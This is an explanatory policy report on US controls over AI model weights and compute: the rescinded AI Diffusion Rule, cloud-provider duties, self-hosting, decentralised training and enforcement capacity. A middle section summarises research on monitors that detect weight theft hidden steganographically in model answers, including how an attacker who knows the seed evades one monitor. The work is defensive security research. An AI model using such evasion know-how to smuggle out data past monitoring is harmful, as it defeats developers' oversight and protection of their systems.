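The licence rules depended on both the destination and where the recipient was headquartered. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could receive the weights without a licence in any country outside Macau and Country Group D:5, if they met the security requirements. Other recipients needed a licence, which BIS would presume it should refuse. An American developer could therefore have put its model in an American company's data centre in Brazil, but would probably not have got permission to give it to a Brazilian cloud company there.

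BIS might not have learned much under the rule about the transfers it allowed. To use the licence exception for chips, an exporter needed a certificate from the buyer and had to send it to BIS for large orders. As BIS described the exception, an exporter of weights had to tell the recipient how BIS classified them and make sure the security measures were in place. BIS would have seen a licence application for the Brazilian cloud company, but apparently would not have received routine notice of the copy in the American data centre.

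### A warning sign for cloud providers

The rule covered cloud providers through a new "red flag", number 28 in BIS's "know your customer" guidance. It applied when a provider helped train a controlled model for a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, outside the United States and the 18 partners.

BIS was particularly concerned about foreign companies' American subsidiaries. If the American subsidiary of an Indian company rented a large cluster in Virginia, training a model there and handing the weights to the subsidiary would not in itself require a licence, because everything stayed in the United States. But the subsidiary might well send the weights to its parent. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to. A provider that ignored the sign of a possible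 export risked liability for helping with an illegal one.

This would have been fairly practical for providers. They can calculate whether a reservation is big enough for 10²⁶ operations and check who owns a customer. They can't see what happens to the file afterwards, but the red flag didn't require them to. It also didn't require them to report the customer, so BIS would have heard nothing from a provider that asked the question and believed a false answer.

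### How the control ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule. BIS's head, Jeffery Kessler, told officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD said the limits could push countries towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule had signalled to 120 countries that they couldn't rely on American AI. The European Commission objected to some EU members being treated as second-tier. The companies' and the Commission's complaints were about access to chips and the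 ranking of countries. The weights control seems to have been rescinded with the rest of the rule without much public argument about its merits.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, and Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release announcing the change was itself legally a rule.

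BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule in its remote-access rule of November 2026, which says that the older rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. National Law Review's list of the new rule's main provisions includes no replacement control on weights.

There is a good case for having dropped 4E091. It relied on counting training operations, which is a weaker measure of a model's abilities every year, and each stronger published model would have reduced what it covered. Customs officers can't see a file cross a border, so BIS would mostly have heard from honest developers, who already have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights.

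But its removal left a gap, which the November rule makes more noticeable because it doesn't cover chips in the United States. A Chinese company that rented 32,500 H100s in Virginia for three months could train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Under 4E091, the company would have needed a licence to send the weights to Beijing, and its cloud provider would have had to ask about its plans. Now neither the computing nor sending the weights would need a licence under these two rules.

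### What still covers weights

Several other restrictions still apply, though none covers advanced weights in general:

- The EAR's restrictions on dealings with Entity List companies, embargoed countries and certain military and weapons users can apply to unpublished weights even though weights are no longer on the control list.
- BIS's January 2026 licence conditions for chips going to China and Macau limit who may receive weights trained on those chips, if the data centre rents them out.
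- The remote-access rule can require a licence for chips abroad that a provider's customer uses to train or supply models for Chinese companies.
- BIS's May 2025 guidance on training models for Chinese companies also carries a threat. If such a model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, the foreign company that trained it may end up on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

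The government can also act against particular models, as the Trump administration did in 2026 when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced ones. The chip bills before Congress in December 2026 mainly concern hardware and remote access to it.

An American developer therefore probably needs no licence to place unpublished weights with an ordinary commercial company in Brazil. It also has no general duty under the EAR to report the transfer to BIS.

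### Limiting what can leave

Licence applications won't reveal theft, so the developer or the firms that run its servers have to notice it. RAND's five levels of security indicate how difficult this is. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable states.

The simplest defence is to limit how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could send 108 TB in a day, or a trillion-parameter model in 13 minutes. If the developer capped outgoing data at 1 TB a day, sending the model would take a whole day. That would give the security team time to react, provided the cap covers every route out.

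A developer can't keep lowering the cap, because the same servers have to send answers to customers, and 500 million answers averaging 2 kilobytes each add up to 1 TB. Someone who had taken over the servers could hide pieces of the weights in the ordinary-looking text of those answers (steganography). A filter that looks for long strings of numbers or strange wording would catch only clumsy attempts.

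### Checking answers against the model

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) relies on a language model's answers being largely reproducible. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The server then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Someone with the same model, question and seed should get almost the same answer, so text altered to carry hidden data will show differences from the reproduced answer.

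Their system has three steps:

1. A server outside the thief's control records every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the answers and checks each token against what the model should have produced.
3. The security team investigates if the differences are too large to be innocent.

The checking server processes the finished answer in one pass instead of generating it again, which typically makes three to five times better use of the hardware. It also needs to check only a small sample. If 1 percent of 500 million daily answers carried stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 of them, and checking the whole sample would mean repeating 0.02 percent of the day's work.

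Honest servers don't always reproduce an answer exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the server picks. The checker therefore estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce each token, and flags the implausible ones.

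A thief who wants to avoid flags is left with the few tokens that the checker would accept at each point. If it would accept only one, the thief can send nothing there. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit. In general:

hidden bits per token ≤ log₂(number of tokens the checker would accept)

Rinberg and colleagues added up this limit for answers to 500 real user prompts, using four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could hide stolen data amounting to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could otherwise carry, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of outgoing traffic a day, the minimum time rises from about one day to more than 200 days, by which time the developer may have a better model. The calculation gives an upper bound on how much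 data a thief could hide, and the researchers expect real thefts to be slower.

The system assumes that the thief cannot tamper with the records, predict which answers the checker will choose, or send data by any other route. It therefore does not protect against an employee who copies a backup or someone who steals a disk. It suits a developer that has already secured those routes, and the researchers intend it mainly for the step from RAND's level 3 to level 4.

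False alarms are another difficulty. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. Even at the lower rate, 250 answers of 300 tokens each would produce seven or eight false flags, so a security team couldn't treat every flag as a theft. The paper leaves each company to decide how to combine the flags.

### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a way to combine the evidence. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper. Their monitor looks at each answer as a whole and asks whether it contains a difference that rounding would rarely cause. It keeps a running score, which starts at 1, and after each answer multiplies it by:

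1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 if it doesn't. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5, the largest value the method would then allow. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and an unsuspicious one halves it. For an honest server that gives suspicious answers 10 percent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. Four suspicious answers in a row would raise it from 1 to about 915.

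The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 0.5 percent chance of reaching that level, however long the monitoring continues. The researchers allow another 0.5 percent for the chance that they have underestimated q, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. Their full version averages seven such scores, each using a different definition of a suspicious difference.

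The tests covered four open models, and 250 honest answers from each were used to set up the monitor. Depending on the model, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatched token, so counting answers with mismatches would have been nearly useless. The monitor caught every simulated theft by an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It raised no alarms in the corresponding tests on honest traffic.

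An attacker who knew the seed could hide a leak better. On one model, the monitor still caught every leak of about 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On another, it missed a slightly faster leak, about 0.030 bits per token, in all 1,000 simulated runs of 250 answers. The method still protects the weights much better than it protects small secrets stored on the same server. At 0.030 bits per token, a server producing 1 TB of text a day (250 billion tokens at four bytes each) would take nearly three years to leak a 1 TB model, but a 256-bit password or encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers.

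The guarantee against false alarms holds only while customers' questions and the serving system resemble those used to set up the monitor. A company that changes its software or attracts different customers may have to set up the monitor again. All the models in these tests were far smaller than the trillion-parameter example.

A cloud provider can't run such a check without the developer's help, because the check requires the questions, the seeds and a trusted copy of the model. The developer could run it on a partner's servers abroad and learn of a theft that the partner had missed or taken part in.

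### Copying a model through its answers

None of these checks would detect distillation, because the server is working properly and its answers are genuine. The copier's model has different weights from the original, so nobody can prove the copying by comparing files. The 4E091 control did not cover distillation either, because BIS placed no new limits on using a model over the internet.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they had done this to improve their own models, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Outsiders can't check these figures without Anthropic's logs.

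If the answers averaged 2 kilobytes, all 16 million would total about 32 gigabytes, or 3 percent of the size of a trillion-parameter model. Spread evenly, that is fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Many ordinary business customers use a model more than that, so neither a limit on each account's use nor an identity check only for heavy users would have stopped the copying.

The developer has to find linked accounts, for example ones that share payment details or internet addresses, or send similar questions at the same time. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts partly through internet addresses and data about the requests. It also described resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once, and mixed the copying with other customers' traffic. When a developer sells its model through a cloud company, the cloud company may know who the customer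 is while the developer knows more about what copying looks like, so they would have to share information to find the network.

The rules on cloud customers would not have helped much. Commerce's 2024 proposal covered companies that rent out computing for customers to run their own software, which someone who only asks a model questions is not doing. The remote-access rule is based on how much computing power a Chinese company receives from a data centre, and 700 questions use very little. The copier may later rent chips to train on the answers, but the cloud provider would see an ordinary training run and could not tell where the text came from.

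## Computing and models with no intermediary

Duties on cloud providers don't cover self-hosting, in which someone trains or runs a model on hardware they control, because no cloud provider has an account in that person's name. Most self-hosting still leaves a trace with whoever sold, housed or powered the equipment.

| Arrangement | Why cloud duties miss it | What still leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
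| A company's own data centre | The company is its own provider | Chip orders, the power connection and the building |
| Colocation | The landlord rents out space and power, not computing | The lease, the power bill and deliveries |
| Chips bought before a rule | The seller had nothing to ask or report at the time | Old invoices and serial numbers |
| Chinese-made chips | The supplier has little reason to report to Washington | Foundry records, if a foundry outside China made them |
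| Open weights on private machines | Nobody rents out computing or serves the model | Perhaps a download record and an invoice for a server or two |
| Training spread over many sites | Each site has only a small part of the job | Traffic between the sites and the search for contributors |

### Who owns frontier computing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory presumably use mostly their parent companies' chips, and xAI owned most of what it used before SpaceX bought it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each developer was using in December 2025:

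| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its own |

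Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together account for roughly 52 percent of the total. The share could range from 36 to 70 percent if every estimate were at the end of its range that most lowers or raises it. Meta also rents some computing from Google and CoreWeave, which would bring the share down. Still, a duty that covered only rented computing would probably miss about half of what these five developers use. Heim and colleagues anticipated this when they proposed applying a provider's duties to companies that train models in their own data centres.

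Companies can also change between owning and renting computing, or do both. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which makes it a cloud provider for part of its fleet, and it uses the rest itself. Anthropic, one of those renters, planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in 2026. A reporting duty based on a company's main business would therefore need constant revision. Basing the duty on the size of a cluster would avoid this, because it would apply whoever was using the cluster.

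Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A government could learn about most of the world's AI chips by asking these five American companies. Their answers would be less useful for finding an unknown developer, who is more likely to own part of the other 29 percent or rent from one of the five.

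### What size gives away

The 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations draw up to 700 watts each, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. The site would need about 45 megawatts, as much as about 35,000 American homes. The power company would certainly know about it, and satellite images could show the halls, the electrical substation and the cooling equipment.

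Officials may hear about a large site years before it opens. US grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests of 200 megawatts or more, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. The first stages of xAI's Colossus and Meta's Orion data centres drew hundreds of megawatts this way. A government that checked only grid connections might have missed them, but generators of that size need fuel, permits and a lot of space.

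Chip purchases are another clue. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses this figure to estimate who owns Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, so its accounts may not show where the chips end up.

Nvidia's accounts also leave out most of Google's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from TPUs. Even full reporting by Nvidia would miss these TPUs, which make up almost a fifth of the world total. For its TPU figures, Epoch AI relies mainly on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google.

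Epoch AI's work is good evidence that outsiders can find large owners of computing power even when no one is required to report it. But its map of large data centres still covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. Its range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Satellite images of a Google data centre would not show an official this division either.

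Smaller sites are much easier to overlook. The US remote-access rule starts to apply at 758 H100s, which need only about one megawatt, an amount a small factory might use. Nobody would pick out such a site from satellite images without already having a reason to look.

### What a colocation landlord knows

A colocation landlord can estimate how much computing a tenant could be doing from the tenant's electricity use. A tenant drawing 10 megawatts could be running about 7,000 H100s. In 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, these would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, too few for a training run of 10²⁶. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the landlord would need to know which generation the tenant has installed.

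The landlord's records contain much less information about who is using the chips. Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia provided it with 68.4 megawatts, but the power bill wouldn't have shown whether Alibaba was using the chips. After export, the remote-access rule's obligations fall on whoever possesses the hardware. In a colocation building, the tenant would normally possess it, so the landlord may never have to ask who logs in to the tenant's servers.

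Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that the law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that colocation operators in particular "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users".

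Officials could compare electricity and import figures to decide which tenants to visit, such as one that drew 45 megawatts but had declared only 1,000 chips. They would still need the tenant's customer records to find out who was using the chips, and the government does not expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027.

### Older and Chinese-made chips

Section 744.24 can apply to chips that a foreign data centre already owns, but the owner may not know that. National Law Review notes that sellers must warn buyers about later changes of use only for transactions on or after the effective date. Someone who bought H100s in 2024 would have received no such warning.

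An owner who uses older chips only for its own work has no cloud customers to check. Chinese companies also legally bought many chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to stay within earlier US limits, such as the H800 and H20. The makers' accounts show roughly how many they sold to China, but not which company has a particular chip after a resale. This problem shrinks somewhat as newer chips become more powerful. A B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so by that measure 1,000 H100s are equivalent to fewer than 300 B300s.

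Chinese-made chips could be a more lasting way to avoid tracking. In May 2025 BIS warned companies everywhere that using advanced Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, "risks violating" the EAR. Mondaq reports that BIS told companies to check with the supplier that all required authorisations were in place before they used the chips. The warning gives a bank in Singapore good reason to avoid the chips but a developer in Shenzhen much less, and the guidance didn't require anyone to tell BIS about a purchase.

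If a Chinese company has its chip design made at a foundry in Taiwan, BIS can learn about it through the foundry rules. If a Chinese foundry makes the chip and a Chinese company installs it in China, every firm involved is in China. The Chinese government could collect the same reports from these firms that the US government wants from American ones, but it would have little reason to share them. Outsiders such as Epoch AI can still estimate how many chips Huawei makes, but they can't trace those chips to particular users.

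Even countries that cooperate with Washington may not record Chinese chips. Malaysia's planned disclosure rule will cover only chips subject to US export controls, so its government could count Nvidia chips accurately and still have little idea how many Huawei chips are in use in the country. For now, the problem is limited because few Chinese chips are available for export. If supply improves, a customer who wants to avoid the US paperwork could move to a data centre that uses Chinese chips, where neither Washington nor the host government requires any.

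### Open weights on private machines

Running a published model takes far less hardware than training one. Two servers can run a trillion-parameter model. Their combined TPP is about 253,000, or 2 percent of the threshold in the remote-access rule, and they draw about as much power as 17 American homes. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on one chip.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, warned in its July update on crypto (FATF, 2026) that criminals could run open-weight models on their own chips to get around the safeguards of commercial AI services. They could then automate deception, the search for software flaws and the planning of payments. FATF describes thefts in which criminals used AI to create false profiles and video interviews, but doesn't say whether they ran the models themselves.

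The hosting site may have a record of the download, and a dealer may have sold the servers, but thousands of honest users leave the same traces. If dealers had to report every sale of two servers, officials would get more reports than they could handle. They are more likely to find the criminal by investigating the theft.

### How to train over slow connections

Large-scale training normally leaves a much bigger footprint because the chips must exchange so much data, but researchers are developing methods that reduce this need. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes two uses for these methods: one large company can link its own distant data centres, or many participants can pool their chips over the internet.

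The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Every site has a copy of the model, processes a different batch of text and works out how each parameter should change. The sites then average their changes and all update their copies before starting the next batch. The time they spend on each exchange is roughly:

seconds = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed in bits per second

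The factor of 2 is included because each site must both send and receive. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this calculation to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days. Training involves about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

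Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a way around this in 2023. They called it DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training. It works as follows:

1. All the sites start with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many batches, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved from the starting copy and shares the differences.
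4. The sites average these differences, use the result to update the starting copy, and repeat the process from there.

The researchers found that sites could process up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In the DeepSeek example, this would cut the communication time from 5,000 years to about ten. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 would reduce it to about 16 months, and a connection of 1 gigabit per second would bring it down to a month. Each site would still need enough chips to hold and train the whole model, so the method would suit small data centres better than home computers.

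Other techniques reduce the traffic further. Sites can send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange. They can also exchange one part of the model while training continues on the others, which avoids long pauses. For participants with small machines, the company Pluralis divides the model so that each machine handles only some of its layers. In later work from Google, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Charles and colleagues, 2026) presents a version intended to be more resilient.

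The main drawback of DiLoCo is that copies trained separately drift apart, which makes their averages less useful. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single cluster. A Chinese developer would need 43 unrelated data centres to keep a run of 10²⁶ operations under the US threshold at every site. On the same assumption, those data centres would have to do about twice as much computing as a single cluster, which would be expensive but affordable for a determined government.

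Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Many machines can generate attempts at a problem with a slightly outdated copy of the model, while a smaller group uses the results to update it. The machines that generate attempts don't have to send one another changes to the model.

### The largest public runs

Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, has published some of the largest examples. Epoch AI's survey of December 2025 also covers runs by Pluralis, Nous Research and Covenant AI:

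| Run | Parameters | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² operations; up to 14 groups of chips at once, on three continents, by the company's count |
| Protocol Model 8B (Pluralis) | 8 billion | Between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 40 billion | Between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on an existing model; more than 800 machines |
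| Covenant72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | Still training in December 2025 |

INTELLECT-1 used only two of the techniques: DiLoCo, with 100 batches between exchanges, and 8-bit numbers. Its sites spent 7 minutes exchanging changes after every 38 minutes of training. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as another trained with a similar amount of computing, so the method evidently works at that size. However, Prime Intellect went back to a centralised setting for its larger model, INTELLECT-3.

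The largest frontier runs have used about 1,000 times as many operations as these. Covenant AI's network, the largest active one in the survey, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, equivalent to roughly 2,300 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed. It would take three and a half years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The leading data centres are about 300 times faster.

The gap has been closing quickly. Since 2020 the largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organisers would have to gather an enormous number of chips. It looked at two earlier networks to see how far they might get:

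- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days a network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024.
- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

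Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. The Bitcoin comparison seems generous, since Bitcoin miners earn money directly from the network and people training an open model may not. But governments also care about models below the frontier. If decentralised training runs grew 20-fold a year from 6 × 10²³ operations, they would pass 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, in less than two years, around the autumn of 2027.

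These public networks are easy to find because some show their progress on public dashboards and they recruit contributors openly, so an official could join one. A developer who wanted secrecy would need to gather chips from people it trusted, which would greatly limit the network's size.

A secret network would also produce traffic. At 8 bits per parameter, each INTELLECT-1 site had to send at least 10 gigabytes at every exchange, about once every 45 minutes. An internet provider could notice such a regular pattern if it knew what to look for. Developers want to exchange parts of the model continuously to speed up training, but this would also even out the traffic and make the training harder to recognise.

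### One owner with many sites

A large company can spread its training much further because it can afford its own cables. Epoch AI worked out how to train one model at 23 sites in the eastern United States with a combined power of 10 gigawatts. Dedicated fibre-optic cables would connect the sites in a ring 4,800 kilometres long. The company wouldn't need DiLoCo, because the sites could exchange updates to the model after every batch.

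Each batch would take about five seconds to process. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, and with a connection of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, the whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. A 100-day run would therefore take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. In 100 days the company could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times as many as were used to train xAI's Grok 4.

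Such a project would be very hard to hide. Each site would draw hundreds of megawatts, and laying the cables would require permits in several states. But officials who looked at each site separately would underestimate the run by a factor of about 23. They would need to record each site's size, owner and connections to the other sites.

For rented computing, the remote-access rule would probably count a single operator's DiLoCo sites as linked data centres. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked sites include those that replicate data "as a unified whole", and DiLoCo sites repeatedly synchronise their copies of the model.

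### What the crypto travel rule shows

Financial regulators have a similar problem with crypto. FATF extended its standards to crypto exchanges and similar firms in 2018 and 2019. Its "travel rule" requires these firms to collect and keep the names and other details of a payment's sender and recipient, and to pass them on with the payment. If Alice sends coins from her account at one exchange to Bob's account at another, both exchanges know who is involved.

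Bob can also keep his coins in an unhosted wallet, which only he controls. Alice's exchange then has no firm to send the details to. If Alice has an unhosted wallet too, they can trade without involving any firm that must report suspicious payments. FATF calls this a structural gap.

Countries were slow to apply the rule even to exchanges. In FATF's surveys, the share of countries that had passed a travel-rule law rose from 39 percent in 2023 to 83 percent (91 of 109 respondents) in 2026. But 55 of those 91 had not yet issued any findings or taken any action over compliance. FATF suggests that many were still setting up their supervision. In the meantime, criminals could use exchanges in countries that did not check compliance.

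Regulators know much less about unhosted wallets. Of 66 countries that rated the risk of direct transactions between users, 58 called it high, yet only 31 of 133 collected data to assess it. Seven years after adopting the rule for crypto, FATF still can't say how much money moves outside it. It tried to measure the total, but the companies' figures differed too much to give a definite answer.

FATF puts extra duties on firms that deal with unhosted wallets. It tells exchanges to screen wallet addresses, watch for suspicious patterns and check risky wallets more strictly. Under an equivalent rule for AI, chip dealers, server makers and data-centre landlords would ask more questions of customers who plan to host their own computing. This would be practical for an order of 5,000 chips but hardly for an order of one.

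Networks with no clear owner have been even harder to regulate. FATF applies its standards to decentralised finance only if somebody controls or sufficiently influences the service. Of 142 countries, 132 had not identified any such service on their territory, and only two had licensed or registered one. Prime Intellect and its competitors are companies that a regulator can contact, but a training network run entirely by its members might have no one to respond.

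Criminals have also adapted to controls on intermediaries. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) covers stablecoins, crypto tokens that usually follow the value of a currency such as the dollar. Many issuers can freeze them at the request of the police. After one issuer froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodian financial group, the group launched its own stablecoin and advertised that nobody could freeze it. Chainalysis, an analytics company cited by FATF, estimates that stablecoins made up 84 percent of illicit crypto transactions in 2025. Many of these transactions involved unhosted wallets, but the estimate doesn't show whether the travel rule drove people to use them.

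The comparison with crypto is too optimistic for published or stolen weights, because no public ledger records copies of a model. Most crypto payments do appear on one, so investigators can follow the coins even when they don't know who owns the wallets. Thieves also usually have to bring stolen crypto back to an exchange to spend it as ordinary money, and someone there may recognise it, whereas they can use stolen weights privately for years.

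The comparison with unhosted wallets is too pessimistic for large training runs. Anyone can create an unhosted wallet in a few seconds, whereas a private cluster of 32,500 H100s requires well over $1 billion of chips, a suitable building and 45 megawatts of power. Few companies make such chips, and each sale passes through firms that already keep records. Those records give a regulator a better starting point for finding large private clusters than FATF has for unhosted wallets.

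## Whether governments can use the information, and what it costs

Records kept by chip suppliers and cloud providers are useful to a government only if officials have time to read them and can send someone to check when the figures look wrong. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for most of this work, and it also controls exports of many other goods, including machine tools and firearms. Once the chips are abroad, BIS also depends on other governments, some of which know less about the chips than US officials do.

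### What BIS has to work with

Congress gave BIS $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026), which would buy fewer than 6,000 H100s at about $40,000 each. The administration had asked for $303 million (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress intended for BIS, or 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016. Its officials told Congress's audit office that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from looking more than a year ahead (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says*, 2025).

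BIS employs fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to The Atlantic, as summarised in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Atlantic also reported that Commerce had moved some agents to Secretary Howard Lutnick's personal security detail, typically three or four at a time. Commerce confirmed the temporary assignments and cited threats against Lutnick. It said it had since increased the number of agents but gave no figure.

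The bureau wants to grow quickly. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* describes its request for 2027, which Congress was still considering in late November 2026:

| | Latest figure | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Special agents | Fewer than 200 | 290 more |
| Export control officers abroad | 25 | More than 65 |
| Enforcement analysts | Not stated | 57 more |
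| Engineers to act as expert witnesses | Not stated | 38 |

The figure of 25 officers abroad is about twice The Atlantic's. It may include unfilled posts, since BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025 and was asking for 30.

These officers, stationed at embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS made in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. If there were 12 of them all year, they averaged about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. The 1,840 checks covered every kind of controlled product, and only 54 took place before shipment. An audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that post-shipment checks reached less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce Department OIG, 2026).

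A small sample can expose a large fraud at one site, as the calculation for Megaspeed's missing chips showed. But someone first has to choose the site, and inspectors will never visit most buyers.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the bureau was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). But he also said that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). His budget request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million.

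Lutnick has argued that agents pay for themselves, bringing in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives this some support, reporting that the enforcement arm cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and produced $192 million in penalties, plus more than $81 million in forfeitures. But one settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of that year's $108 million in civil penalties. The total depends heavily on whether BIS closes a large case against an American company with money to pay. A shell company in Hong Kong may never pay anything, and the total doesn't measure how many smuggled chips BIS finds.

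### What the monthly reports add

Under the remote-access rule, suppliers must report on chips for Malaysia and the four other licence countries by the first business day of the month after a shipment, according to National Law Review. A supplier could therefore report a shipment made on 1 December 2026 as late as 4 January 2027, and the chips could have moved again by then.

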